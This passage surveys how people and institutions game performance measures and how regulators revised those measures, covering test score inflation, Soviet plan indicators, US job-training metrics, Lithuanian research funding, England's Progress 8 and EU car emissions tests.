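Evidence from Kentucky does not depend on settling the argument over definitions. In the early 1990s the state introduced a test that carried financial rewards and sanctions for schools and used mostly written answers and practical tasks instead of multiple choice. The legislature required the test to follow the content of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no stakes for schools. Koretz reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard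 deviation on the state test in two years and not at all on NAEP. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

Kentucky's test had real stakes, and its content matched the audit measure unusually well. Its results also suggest that moving away from multiple choice does not by itself prevent score inflation. The field's handbook now accepts, as a practical consequence, that evidence collected when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using that test for accountability (*Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16*, 2026).

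### The sawtooth pattern

The mathematics scores in the 1991 study follow what testing specialists call the sawtooth pattern. Scores drop when a new test arrives, rise quickly for a couple of years and then level off, sometimes with a slow decline. Hoff (2000), in *Testing's Ups and Downs Predictable*, quotes Koretz calling the pattern "pretty much universal". Robert Linn, another of the 1991 researchers, adds that policymakers often become impatient when scores stop rising and look for a new test, which starts the cycle again.

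In Washington state, the share of fourth-graders who met the mathematics standard rose from 21.4% in 1997 to 37.3% in 1999. Maryland's test included experiments and essays, yet its pass rate also rose, from 31.7% in 1993 to 44.1% in 1998, before slipping in 1999. Koretz attributed Maryland's low start partly to unusual tasks that teachers found hard to explain the first time. By the second year, teachers could give students the help they needed.

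Scores can rise from the first year of a new test to the second because students learned more, because they got used to the format or because teachers learned to game the test. Getting used to the format makes scores more accurate if the first-year results were too low, while gaming makes them less accurate. Both raise scores, so this rise is especially hard to interpret. An authority that uses the first year as its baseline may report progress even if students learned no more than before.

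This suggests that a new test may give trustworthy trends for only a short time. Much of the recovery in mathematics scores in the 1991 study came by the second year, and Kentucky's reading gains had diverged from NAEP results after two years. These are only two cases, and scores may not recover at all, as reading in the 1991 district shows.

Later evidence makes the pattern look less universal. *Study Disputes 'Plateau Effect' in Test Scores* (Sawchuk, 2009) describes a report by the Center on Education Policy, a research group. The report covered 55 score trends in 16 states, each at least six years long and based on an unchanged test. Only 15 levelled off, while 21 rose steadily and 19 zigzagged upward.

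Jack Jennings, the group's president, suggested that the earlier studies had found more plateaus because states then reused questions, which made it easier to prepare students. By the 2000s states put more emphasis on fresh questions each year. If he is right, refreshing a test changes the shape of the rise, but a steady rise could still come from either steady learning or growing score inflation. Bruce Fuller, an education researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that NAEP generally had not shown matching gains.

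In Indiana, scores did not make the usual recovery. The state introduced a tougher test in 2015, and the share of students passing both English and mathematics fell by 22 percentage points to 53.5%. Two years later it was 51.5%, according to Chalkbeat's *Want to boost test scores?*. Unfamiliarity with the test probably explains little of the fall, since it should have worn off by then. Derek Briggs, a testing researcher at the University of Colorado, suggested that the new test might require skills that are harder to coach.

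Indiana's flat scores could mean that replacement worked, or that the test was harder and schools did not improve their teaching. Briggs thought it was too soon to explain the results fully. Michigan's scores were also flat, while other states still had the sawtooth pattern.

### Audit items inside a live test

Comparing the test with an audit measure is the obvious way to settle such questions, but a suitable measure may not exist. NAEP covers only three grades and does not run every year. Separate audit tests also tend to use a different scale, and students may not try as hard on them. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, therefore proposed that the live test include audit items, questions designed to be less vulnerable to test preparation.

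The design starts from two kinds of preparation that can inflate scores. In reallocation, teachers spend more time on topics that the test emphasises and less on other topics that matter, so the total score overstates how well students know the subject. In coaching, teachers focus on incidental details of the test, so students may get a question right without the skill it is supposed to measure.

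Koretz gives an example from New York's seventh-grade mathematics test. One standard required students to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. Five questions tested this standard over four years, and four of them asked which of four numbers was largest. A teacher could tell students to pick the number with the largest raised digit and, if two tied, the one with the larger number in front. Students could follow this rule without knowing what an exponent is.

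A content audit item tests important material that the regular questions leave out, so it can reveal reallocation. To reveal coaching, a designer can use a style audit item, which presents the same material as the regular questions in a different way. For scientific notation, students might be asked how many times larger one number is than another. The designer has to avoid making the question harder for reasons unrelated to coaching.

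Suppose students answer 60% of the regular questions correctly in the first year and 75% three years later, while their scores on the audit items rise from 55% to 60%. Scores rose 15 points on the regular questions and 5 points on the audit items, so the estimated inflation gap is 10 points, provided that a point of improvement means the same on both sets.

The calculation needs audit items from the first year, when designers may not yet know what to write. Koretz warns that two or three rounds may pass before the predictable patterns in a test become clear. If designers add audit items only then, they have no starting point free of inflation, so they can find out whether inflation grew more in some schools than in others, but not how much there was overall.

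Writing new questions each year does not solve this problem. Testing agencies usually repeat a few questions from one year to the next and use them to put both tests on the same scale. If coaching has made those questions easier for students, the standard calculation counts the improvement as learning and builds the inflation into the scale. Keeping the repeated questions secret is not enough, because coaching on similar questions can have the same effect.

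Koretz notes that schools' scores on a high-stakes test can become severely inflated and still correlate just as closely with their scores on an audit test. If every school gains about the same number of undeserved points, the schools' order hardly changes. The inflated scores might still be good enough for an authority that only wants to rank schools, but they would mislead one that wants to know whether children are learning more.

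*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of audit items, which used mathematics tests in three grades where earlier work had found inflation. The audit items detected inflation in many of the comparisons, even though the conditions biased the results toward finding too little, but they detected none in a number of others. Because the researchers already knew that there was inflation, these null results suggest that an audit that finds no inflation is weak evidence that a test is free of gaming.

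Koretz also reports that inflation differed between types of schools in pilot work. A live test has room for only a few audit items, so the estimates may be too unreliable to judge a single school. Koretz and Béguin hope that the items will discourage coaching as well as detect it, because teachers would have less to gain from preparing students for one predictable kind of question. The trials tested only whether the items could detect inflation.

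## Soviet planning: new indicators under the same bonuses

Between 1965 and 1979 Soviet planners changed the main measure of industrial performance several times, but bonuses still depended on whichever measure was in force. The planners called these measures indicators. Each enterprise, typically a state-owned factory, received a plan with a target for each indicator. Meeting the targets added to a fund from which managers and workers drew bonuses.

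Kushnirsky's *Soviet Planning*, written in 1981, describes how managers responded to each change. Before he emigrated, Kushnirsky had worked for almost 14 years in a research institute of Gosplan, the State Planning Committee. He thought most planners were competent and unfairly blamed, so he may be too kind to them. Planners, he writes, would introduce an indicator as a remedy, its faults would appear, specialists would write memos, and after a few years another indicator would replace it. He thought nobody discussed the faults in advance partly because planners had to show some improvement and could not propose changing the system itself.

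### From gross output to sales

Before 1965 the main indicator was the gross value of output, which included unfinished goods. Managers could complete too few products and still meet the plan by accumulating half-made ones. They also understated their stock of unfinished goods when drawing up the plan and overstated it when reporting results.

In *On Improving Industrial Management*, Soviet prime minister Kosygin (1965) also complained to the Communist Party's Central Committee that enterprises often made poor goods that nobody wanted and still counted as having fulfilled their plans. He proposed judging enterprises by the goods they sold. A factory with bad products would then have trouble selling them and miss its target. Liberman (1965), in *Economic Methods and the Effectiveness of Production*, wrote that the change put production under the economic control of purchasers.

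Profit became an indicator too, both as a total and per ruble of capital, to discourage waste. The reform also cut the number of targets. Of the four for labour (productivity, number of staff, average wage and total wages), only total wages remained.

The first results looked good. Kosygin described a trial in five trucking organisations in Moscow and Leningrad, which received fewer targets and more freedom to spend their profits. In four months they cut empty runs by 15%, carried 34% more freight and more than doubled their profits. But the trial was short, and the organisations gained new freedoms at the same time as new indicators, so the indicators may not have caused the improvement.

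As sales became more important across industry, managers began to favour goods that used a lot of materials, energy and bought-in parts. Suppose two machines each sell for 100 rubles, but one contains 80 rubles' worth of purchased metal and parts and the other only 20. Both count equally toward sales, although the first takes much less work in the factory. An enterprise that chose such products could exceed its ruble sales target and still make fewer machines than planned.

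Rising prices also helped enterprises meet their sales targets. Between 1975 and 1980 the average price of machine tools rose by 42.5% and that of trucks by 43.7%. Planners assumed low price growth, hoping to hold prices down. Actual prices usually ended up 0.5 to 1% above the plan, so enterprises could exceed their targets without producing more. Harrison adds that enterprises bargained prices up by introducing "new" products. Some of these may really have been better, so it is hard to say how much of the price growth was gaming.

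The new sales indicator directly encouraged waste in the energy industries. Power suppliers pressed other enterprises to take as much energy as possible, especially near the end of the year if the suppliers risked missing their sales targets. Planners dropped the indicator for the electricity and gas industries in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis had made the waste harder to ignore.

National income figures provide a rough check on whether the switch to sales made reported results more accurate. Harrison sets the official growth rates beside two independent estimates, one by the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin and one by the US Central Intelligence Agency:

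| Period | Official growth, % a year | Khanin | CIA | Official minus Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 |

In the five years after the reform, official growth sped up, while Khanin's estimate of growth fell slightly and the CIA's hardly changed. The gap between the official figures and both estimates therefore widened. If the new indicators had reduced exaggeration, one would expect it to have narrowed. But the figures cover the whole economy and the estimates are uncertain, so they cannot show how much of the gap came from enterprises gaming their targets.

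### The return of detailed targets

By the early 1970s planners saw that when one indicator counted more toward bonuses, results on the others got worse. An enterprise could raise its sales by spending more on materials, or on wages up to its limit, and its bonus fund would still grow. So in 1973 planners restored the compulsory target for labour productivity. They measured productivity as gross output per worker, which includes the value of purchased materials. The target therefore did not stop managers from favouring products with expensive materials, which could raise measured productivity as easily as sales.

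Production costs were rising as well, and some Gosplan specialists wanted to bring back a cost target. But new products often cost more to make at first, so a cost target would discourage enterprises from introducing them, and the government had just declared 1971–75 the five-year plan of quality. Planners instead tightened the norms for how much material and energy each product should use. When quality failed to improve much, they added a target in 1976 for the share of an enterprise's output in the top quality category.

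Soviet planners also tried to make enterprises honour their contracts. A factory could meet its total sales target by delivering too much of some products and too little of others, leaving some customers without parts they needed. In 1976–77 planners devised a rule that subtracted the value of the goods an enterprise failed to deliver from its planned sales, and counted only the remainder toward bonuses. Extra deliveries of one product could no longer make up for missing deliveries of another.

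Suppose an enterprise has contracts worth 100 million rubles. It delivers 15 million too much to some customers and 12 million too little to others. Its sales of 103 million would beat its plan, but the correction reduces the amount credited to 88 million.

In 1979 the correction reduced bonus funds by 128 million rubles, but Kushnirsky reports that it had little effect on deliveries. The reduction was less than a thousandth of the previous year's wages in the productive sectors, which were about 157 billion rubles. Plans, product mixes and delivery terms also changed so often that planners struggled to tell which enterprises had broken a contract. Managers could also use about 30 special bonus funds to make up for a penalty.

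Planners eventually returned to specifying the goods themselves. The annual plan covered about 4,000 products in 1963–64. The reform reduced this to around 2,700 by the end of the decade, but the number was back to about 4,000 by 1981. Garvy (1977) observed in *The Reform Ten Years Later* that officials often added new rules without removing old ones, so the reform made the system more complicated.

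### Net output in 1979

A resolution of July 1979 replaced sales as the main basis for bonuses with growth in labour productivity, improvements in quality and completed deliveries. It also required planners to calculate productivity from net output instead of gross output. Net output excludes the cost of purchased materials, so the change was meant to stop managers from gaining by choosing products with expensive inputs.

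Enterprises found it hard to calculate their true net output, partly because they did not know how to divide overheads among products. Planners therefore assigned each product a fixed amount of credit:

N = W(1 + K) + π

Here W is the production workers' wages, K is the ratio of other employees' pay to those wages, and π is a standard profit. In the earlier example, the machine with 80 rubles of purchased inputs would now count for far less than the other one.

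Kushnirsky predicted that managers would switch from material-intensive products to labour-intensive ones. The resolution limited the number of employees, but he thought managers would still choose labour-intensive goods for the workers they had. The switch helps a factory that is short of metal, as Soviet factories often were, because it can earn more credit from the metal it has. It doesn't help a factory that is short of workers if the new product earns twice the credit but takes twice the labour.

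He also expected enterprises to ask for as many employees as possible in their plans. They could then cut the number a little each year and report steady growth in productivity.

These were forecasts, and the new indicator had only a limited trial. The ministries were to adopt it gradually from 1981, but Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, called the 1979 decree "virtually stillborn". The record therefore supports firmer conclusions about sales than about net output.

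### The ratchet

Planners based an enterprise's next target on its last result. This ratchet effect gave managers a reason to spread an improvement over several years, even when the enterprise could make it at once. Harrison describes the effect as a tax on high productivity. Enterprises that produced more than planners expected received praise and bonuses at first, and then a more demanding target in all future plans.

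A hypothetical factory produces 100 units a year, has a target of 100 and could produce 110. It earns a bonus for each unit above target, and its next target equals its latest output. If it produces 110 at once, it earns a bonus on 10 units in the first year, but the target then rises to 110 and the staff have to keep producing 110 with no further bonus. If it instead raises output by two units a year, it earns the same total bonus over five years for less work, because it produces only 30 extra units in that time rather than 50.

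This example applies whether the units are rubles of gross output, rubles of sales or output per worker. The norms for materials worked in a similar way. Gosplan based them on what an enterprise had used the year before and then required a reduction, so enterprises kept their norms high enough to leave room for the cut.

The reformers of 1965 knew that enterprises sought low targets. Kosygin blamed the practice of giving bonuses mainly for exceeding the plan. To encourage enterprises to accept ambitious targets, the reform now paid a higher bonus per unit for output within the plan than for output above it. According to Kushnirsky, enterprises set even lower targets, because missing the plan brought penalties and they could make up for the lower rate on above-plan output by exceeding the plan by more.

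An example shows why the risk of penalties matters most. Suppose a factory will produce 110 units in a good year and 95 in a bad one, with equal chances. It earns 1 for each planned unit, 0.6 for each unit above plan and nothing if it misses the plan. With a target of 110, it earns 110 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, an average of 55. With a target of 95, it earns 104 in a good year and 95 in a bad one, an average of 99.5. The higher target pays more only if the manager can be confident of meeting it, and managers who depended on unreliable suppliers rarely could.

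In the 1970s planners tried another approach. They fixed a basic bonus fund in the five-year plan and increased it if an enterprise accepted higher targets in its annual plan. Kushnirsky cites a formula by the economist Joseph Berliner:

B = B₀ + W₀[kᵥ(V − V₀) + kₚ(P − P₀) + kₗ(L − L₀)]

B₀ is the basic fund and W₀ is the wage bill from before the five-year plan. V, P and L are the annual targets for output growth, profit rate and productivity growth, and V₀, P₀ and L₀ are the five-year plan's figures for the same three indicators. The k's set how much each indicator counts.

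This would have weakened the ratchet if the five-year figures had been stable and realistic. But they were generally higher than the annual targets, and by the third year of a plan they were almost useless. Enterprises could seldom volunteer for more.

In 1967, planners promised to suspend the ratchet at the Shchekino chemical works. The works could cut staff, keep the same total for wages and divide the savings among the remaining workers, provided that it met its output targets. Within three years it had cut its workforce by about 15%, and output per worker had more than doubled. The government extended the scheme to thousands of other enterprises. But Harrison explains that once the works had given up its spare workers, planners had more to gain by taking the savings than by keeping their promise, so they changed the rules repeatedly until they had taken them. Bonuses disappeared, effort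 slackened, and by the early 1980s the works was reportedly failing. Elsewhere, managers tended to adopt the scheme in name only and keep their spare workers in another part of the enterprise.

Supervising ministries adjusted the targets as well. After eleven months of 1979, about 6,600 of the country's roughly 43,000 enterprises were behind on their production plans. By the end of December, only 2,800 were. According to an article that Kushnirsky cites, most of this improvement came from ministries lowering the targets in December. Ministries answered to Gosplan for the same plans, so they too gained from a better score, and changing the indicator would not have removed that motive either.

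### Fixed prices and powerless buyers

One interpretation of this history is that planners kept choosing bad indicators. Another is that the choice hardly mattered, because managers could have gamed any indicator when officials fixed prices and customers could not refuse bad goods.

The reformers accepted part of this argument. Both Kosygin and Liberman said the reform required better prices, and the government revised wholesale prices in 1967, raising the average price of coal by 80% and of electricity by 25%. But officials still set prices mostly by adding a markup to average costs. They had tens of thousands of prices to set, and the prices reflected costs from many different years. Harrison points out that managers with more freedom then responded to accidental differences in price and neglected some goods the country needed. Profits were also a poor measure of how well an enterprise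 was managed. In the clothing industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst, but sales depended heavily on the fabric each factory happened to receive.

Buyers were also poorly placed to discipline producers. A customer that complained might get worse deliveries later and miss its own plan. The state arbitration service handled thousands of complaints about broken contracts every year, and the buyer was always the injured party. Kushnirsky gives the example of a factory that makes poor boots and counts them as sold once a trade organisation takes them, even if they then sit in shops for years. The sales indicator was supposed to reflect customers' judgement, but it counted sales to a middleman that had little reason to refuse the boots.

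The energy suppliers are the best evidence for the rival reading. In a market economy, a power company that tries to sell more electricity usually does no harm, because customers will not pay for power they cannot use. Soviet enterprises could expect the state to cover their costs, so they had little reason to refuse power they did not need. The same indicator would have done much less harm if buyers had been more careful.

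The rival reading also predicts that some tricks will work under several indicators, and price increases did. A higher price raised gross output, sales and profit. Net output was less vulnerable to price increases, but officials fixed the credit for each product, and this credit was itself a kind of price that could be wrong in the same ways.

Kushnirsky thinks that even free trade between enterprises would not have been enough. Managers did not pay for materials out of their own pockets or bear the losses when a product failed, so two enterprises could agree on a contract that earned both of them bonuses but served consumers badly. Hewett thinks that changing what enterprises were rewarded for could not achieve much as long as the ministries above them still had to meet quantity targets.

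But some indicators could work. Coal miners received normal pay for meeting a basic target and double pay for output beyond it, and Kushnirsky reports that this raised productivity. Coal can be measured in tonnes, so the indicator did not need prices, and miners could not switch to a more profitable product. Work teams that received a fixed sum for finishing a job also worked very hard, though some ignored safety rules and got hurt. By contrast, a machine-building plant makes many products. Planners could add these up only by giving each one a value in rubles, which let managers choose the products with the most favourable values.

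The choice of indicator also affected which tricks worked. Unfinished stock stopped counting once planners switched to sales, and expensive materials would have stopped counting under net output. The two readings are therefore partly compatible. Each indicator determined how managers gamed it, while fixed prices and weak buyers help explain why planners kept ending up with indicators that were easy to game.

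The evidence is harder to interpret because the reform was only partly implemented. Garvy found that officials never introduced some of the promised measures, and that many directors and bureaucrats resisted the rest. During the transition, enterprises under the new rules did only modestly better than those still under the old ones. Harrison sees no strong evidence that the reform raised or lowered economic growth. The Soviet government also never kept one indicator in place while letting customers refuse bad goods, which would have been the most direct test of how much gaming the indicator caused.

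## Public programmes and regulators that revised gamed measures

Soviet planners had few reliable figures for checking what enterprises reported. Other governments that revised gamed measures sometimes had better evidence, because researchers could run an experiment, compare pupils' records across years or interview the people being measured.

### Job training in the United States

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid for the training of poor people at more than 620 local centres. Congress wanted the training to raise their earnings, but measuring that requires knowing what the trainees would have earned without it. Researchers found this out for 16 of the centres by randomly choosing which applicants to train and which to turn away for 18 months. The study took seven years and by one estimate cost over $21 million.

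The Department of Labor needed a quicker and cheaper measure, so it mainly rewarded centres for the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. In 1987 the average award was about 7% of a centre's budget, according to *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011). Centres could spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, and local politicians liked to cite awards as evidence of success against poverty.

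Centres were gaming similar measures before the awards existed. The department had tried these measures in the previous programme without attaching money to them, and centres chose when each trainee officially left. They kept some unemployed trainees on their books for two or three years after last having contact with them, so these trainees did not count as failures. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes the changes that followed.

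Under the 1982 Act, the department required centres to remove anyone who had received no training for 90 days. This ended the indefinite delays but left centres a 90-day window, which they used in a consistent way:

- If trainees had a job on the last day of training, the centre usually removed them at once, before they could lose it.
- If they found a job during the next 90 days, the centre removed them as soon as it began.
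- If they found no job, the centre waited until the window closed.

The centres recorded results at the time that gave them the highest score. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been 20% lower on average if centres had recorded results on the day training ended.

Courty and Marschke found that, at the end of the financial year, centres far above or far below their standard removed unemployed trainees sooner than centres close to it. Waiting might also have been good practice, since it gave caseworkers time to find people jobs, but that doesn't easily explain why centres close to their standard waited longer. The award gave them a reason to. Suppose a centre needs an employment rate of 64%, and 130 of the 200 people who have left so far had jobs, which is 65%. Ten more have finished training and are unemployed. If the centre removes them now, its rate falls to 62%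 and it loses the award, so it does better to wait until the new year. A centre at 75% can remove the ten now and still pass easily, and a centre at 50% will miss the award either way.

The centres that did this most also produced the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke infer that staff who spent time tracking dates had less time for training. But the association could also arise if badly run centres were more likely both to train people poorly and to game the measure.

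In 1990 the department dropped the measures taken on the day trainees left. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, had suggested that these measures pushed centres toward quick job placement and away from training with lasting effects. The new measures covered trainees' employment and earnings over the three months after they left. The department also dropped a measure of cost per job. Because budgets were fixed, a centre could lower its cost per job only by having more trainees in work on the day they left, which encouraged the same quick placements.

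Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at some of the centres in early 1994. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question said that caseworkers now kept track of trainees until the thirteenth week, when the follow-up ended. One centre telephoned trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Another called in week 10 and tried to find jobs by week 13 for those who were unemployed. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and some asked employers to be patient with struggling recruits, but the help stopped after week 13.

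Courty and Marschke suspect that the centres had simply shifted their attention to a date three months later. That may be too harsh, because childcare can help someone keep a job long term. The new measures differed in how easy they were to game. A job that starts in week 13 counts as a complete success if the measure is employment in that week, but as only one week out of 13 if the measure is weeks worked. The survey was small and managers mostly answered from memory, so it shows how centres responded but not whether gaming fell overall.

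None of these changes dealt with how centres chose their trainees. The department adjusted each centre's standard for local conditions and some characteristics of its trainees, but a centre could still do well by enrolling people who would have found work anyway. Researchers call this cream-skimming. When a new law replaced the programme in 2000, the department began comparing trainees' earnings before and after training, which should have made cream-skimming less rewarding. It also extended the follow-up to six months and surveyed trainees and employers about their satisfaction.

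The comparison of earnings is also flawed, because people often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, so their earnings would tend to recover even if the training were useless. Cream-skimming also seems to have continued. Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, quote the General Accounting Office's 2002 conclusion that the need to meet performance levels "may be the driving factor" in who received services.

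In an earlier paper with the same title, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) used data from the experiment and found that cream-skimming had only small effects on the programme's efficiency. Their results suggest that the larger problem was the short-term measures, which were weakly related to trainees' long-term gains, and sometimes related in the wrong direction. For example, good training may lead someone to go back to school, which lowers their earnings in the months that the department measured. A three-month follow-up would have this fault even if no centre gamed it. Smith's review of the evidence concludes that the standards did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings, and that they encouraged attempts to game them.

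Courty and Marschke are more hopeful about revision. They think the department learned from each round and the changes were improvements, though they cannot rule out politics or lobbying as reasons for them. They recommend careful monitoring and "perhaps frequent revision" because designers cannot foresee every trick. But the department took years to find and correct each fault, and Courty and Marschke say the expense of monitoring and revising may make such systems uneconomical for many organisations.

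### A test for distortion

A new measure that closely follows the real goal before it carries rewards may follow it less closely afterwards, because people then gain by gaming it. For example, centres with high employment rates might also produce the largest earnings gains, which would make the employment rate look like a good target, but that relationship could weaken once the rate is rewarded. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, therefore compare the relationship before and after the measure carries rewards. If it weakens, they conclude that the measure is distorted.

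Here is an invented example with three centres:

| Centre | Employment rate before rewards | Earnings gain before | Employment rate after rewards | Earnings gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $500 | 72% | $400 |
| B | 60% | $600 | 62% | $580 |
| C | 70% | $700 | 70% | $700 |

Before the rewards, the correlation between employment rate and earnings gains across the centres is 1. Then centre A has its staff work on timing departures. It now has the best employment rate but the worst training, and the correlation falls to about −0.3.

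A weaker correlation can also mean that people are doing real work in the wrong proportions. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, explain that Courty and Marschke distinguish this from gaming by also checking the covariance. The covariance depends on both how much the two quantities vary and how closely they move together. If it falls too, and the overall incentives are at least as strong as before, the test indicates gaming. In the example, the covariance changes from positive to negative.

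Courty and Marschke applied the test to the job-training programme and found evidence of distortion, which Sloof and van Praag describe as "weak support". The programme suited the test unusually well because the experiment had produced estimates of the training's actual effects.

Outside such a setting, the test can mislead. Companies may adopt a measure when it happens to be tracking their value closely. The relationship will then tend to weaken by chance, just as lucky top scorers tend to do worse on a second test. Sloof and van Praag studied American companies that began paying executives by Economic Value Added, a measure of profit after a charge for the capital used. They compared changes in these companies with changes in similar ones that did not adopt the measure. They concluded that executives could game it, but that it might still be less distorted than the alternatives.

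The test can also miss gaming that raises every centre's score equally, and correlations between school tests have the same weakness. A fall in the correlation also does not settle whether to replace a measure. Suppose the old measure's correlation with the true goal is 0.3 under rewards. A new measure whose correlation drops from 0.8 to 0.5 is clearly distorted, but it is still a better guide to the goal than the old one.

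### Research funding in Lithuania

From 2006 to 2018, Lithuania distributed all its state funding for research by a formula that gave most of the weight to publications. Policymakers wanted researchers to publish in respected international journals, so they gave the highest scores to articles in journals listed in Web of Science, a commercial database. In *Quantitative research assessment and its unintended consequences*, Dagienė (2025) uses regulations, publication records and 57 interviews to trace what followed.

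At first, most of the articles Lithuanian researchers published in listed journals appeared in foreign ones. Around 2009, however, many Lithuanian journals became listed, including some that the universities owned. A university could then publish its own staff's articles and receive the top score for them.

From 2010 the government added two citation requirements. A journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its recent articles receive, had to exceed 20% of the average for its field. More than 20% of its citations also had to come from journals that were above average in their own fields. One policymaker recalled that only one Lithuanian journal, *Baltic Astronomy*, passed at the time.

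This made most home journals worthless for funding, but it also gave universities a stronger reason to inflate citations. In 2011 a Lithuanian researcher working abroad wrote three critical articles for a popular news site. One described a university that published 19 journals, six of them edited by its current and former rectors, and accused it of inflating their citation figures. Another reported that staff at a second university had been told to cite particular publications. Universities admitted to manipulation and promised to change, but in 2014 another researcher wrote that the practices were continuing. Some may have begun before the citation rules, so the rules were probably not the only cause.

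The government paused its annual assessments for three years. In 2015 it dropped the requirement about where citations came from and began listing "suspended" journals, whose articles would earn nothing. The lists led to the rejection of 675 articles in 11 Lithuanian journals and 334 in 130 foreign ones from 2012 to 2019.

The suspensions had some effect. One of the three largest universities published far less in the affected journals afterwards, but the other two cut back only slightly. The effect was limited partly because nobody could predict the lists. The same journal might be suspended one year and accepted the next, so universities submitted everything in case it was accepted. Another reason was that promotions still depended on the number of articles in Web of Science, whether or not the government paid for them.

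Universities found other ways to adapt. Some made reciprocal publishing agreements with "friendly" journals in Poland, Romania and the Czech Republic. Several rectors and deans gave up their editorships, sometimes passing them to close colleagues. Many of the researchers with the most rejected articles switched to foreign publishers, especially MDPI, whose journals some academics consider controversial. *Medicina*, a Lithuanian medical journal that was never suspended, formed a partnership with MDPI and grew from 109 articles in 2018 to 1,840 in 2022.

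The study shows that researchers changed where they published, but the government had asked them to publish abroad, so the move was not necessarily gaming. To decide, someone would have to judge whether the research itself had improved, which the study does not measure.

Dagienė and her co-authors think the cycle persisted because senior academics wrote the rules. These academics served as rectors, journal editors, expert assessors and sometimes ministers, while producing many of the articles that the state assessed. They also went to court, and after the Constitutional Court ruled in 2007 on publication requirements for academic posts, the government removed the top scores for Web of Science articles in the social sciences and humanities. It restored them in 2015, but removed them again for the humanities in 2017. A civil servant attributed the difference to better lobbying by the humanities.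 *Insular policy feedback*, published by Leiden Madtrics, argues that new indicators will reproduce the old behaviour if the same people continue to design the rules and compete under them.

The suspensions count somewhat against this explanation, because they fell most heavily on the largest universities and on some of their most powerful people. A former rector had 32 articles rejected, more than anyone else. So influential academics could not always protect themselves, though their influence may explain why reform was slow. When the government moved to 60% peer review and 40% metrics in 2018, they went to court again.

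### School league tables in England

For years, England's main published measure of a secondary school was the share of its pupils who got a grade C or better in at least five GCSE subjects, including English and mathematics. Pupils take GCSE exams at about age 16. Raising a pupil's grade from an F to an E or from a B to an A did not improve the school's result on this measure, but raising it from a D to a C could, so schools had a strong reason to concentrate on pupils near the threshold.

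In 2013 the government announced a replacement, Progress 8, and first published it for all schools in 2016. It compares each pupil's results across eight subject slots with those of pupils who had similar attainment at the end of primary school. A school's score is the average over its pupils, so a one-grade improvement raises the score whether the pupil's attainment is high or low.

*School accountability and fairness* (Burgess and Thomson, 2020) compared pupils near the old borderline with those above and below it, using records of all pupils in state-funded schools for the four years before the change and the two years after it. In English and mathematics, pupils below the borderline gained 0.06 standard deviations relative to borderline pupils, and those above it gained 0.01. FFT Education Datalab, a research group that analyses school data, later updated the lower group's gain to 0.07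 and found that it had grown in each of the first three years. Tes reported that this gain equals about an eighth of a grade in each subject.

A survey of more than 400 school leaders and teachers also suggests that schools generally moved extra sessions from borderline pupils to pupils who were falling behind. Together with the exam results, this is fairly good evidence that the new measure reduced one kind of gaming, the favouring of borderline pupils. Burgess and Thomson call their results supportive but not "clinching", partly because the trends began to shift after the measure was announced but before it took effect. England's exam regulator also limits how much national results can rise each year, so the study could detect a shift of attention between groups of pupils but could not show whether schools taught better overall.

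The effect may have been small partly because the old target still mattered outside the tables. Employers and colleges continued to ask for a C in English and mathematics, not a Progress 8 score. A school that kept helping borderline pupils might have been serving them well.

Schools' choice of qualifications changed much more. They entered pupils for qualifications that would fill the eight slots, and the change came mostly from dropping those that did not count. The government had caused a similar shift two years earlier, when it shortened the list of vocational qualifications that counted in the tables. In both cases, schools stopped using the excluded qualifications but still chose with the tables in mind. Many entered pupils for the European Computer Driving Licence, a short course in office software that filled a slot, until the government removed it from the tables.

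Progress 8 may also have created a new reason to exclude pupils. FFT Education Datalab's *Who's left will Progress 8 reduce incentives to lose low attaining pupils* (2017) describes a class in which nobody is likely to reach a C. A disruptive pupil in that class hardly affected the school's figures under the old measure, but can lower many pupils' scores under Progress 8 because everyone's progress counts. It describes an incentive but does not show that exclusions rose. The University of Bristol's *Is it worth calculating Progress 8 anymore?* proposes counting every pupil who attended a school in proportion to the time spent there, so that pupils the school removed would still count towards its score.

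England could also have abolished the tables, as Wales did after it gained control of its education policy. Burgess and Thomson cite a study that found Welsh pupils' results then fell behind those of similar pupils in England, most of all among lower-ability pupils and those from poorer areas.

### Car emissions in the European Union

Until 2017, European regulators measured new cars' carbon dioxide emissions with a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The test used gentle acceleration, and its loose rules let manufacturers prepare unusually efficient test cars. By the mid-2010s, cars on the road were emitting about 40% more than their official figures. The EU then phased in the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which has faster driving and stricter rules for preparing the car.

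During the changeover, manufacturers briefly gained by scoring well on the old test (NEDC) and badly on the new one (WLTP). Their limits up to 2020 still depended on the NEDC, but the EU planned to define later limits as percentage cuts from a WLTP starting point. Suppose a manufacturer's cars emit 120 grams per kilometre on the new test and it declares 126. A required cut of 15% then gives it a limit of 107.1 grams instead of 102. It can make almost a third of that cut by declaring the true figure, without changing its cars.

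In July 2018 the European Commission reported evidence that this was happening. Manufacturers could declare a higher value than they had measured, and in the Commission's data the declared values were on average 4.5% higher, and in some cases as much as 13%. Some test cars had also run with the fuel-saving stop-start system switched off or had started with a depleted battery, both of which raise emissions. In response, the EU required manufacturers to report the measured values and used those to calculate the starting point for the later limits.

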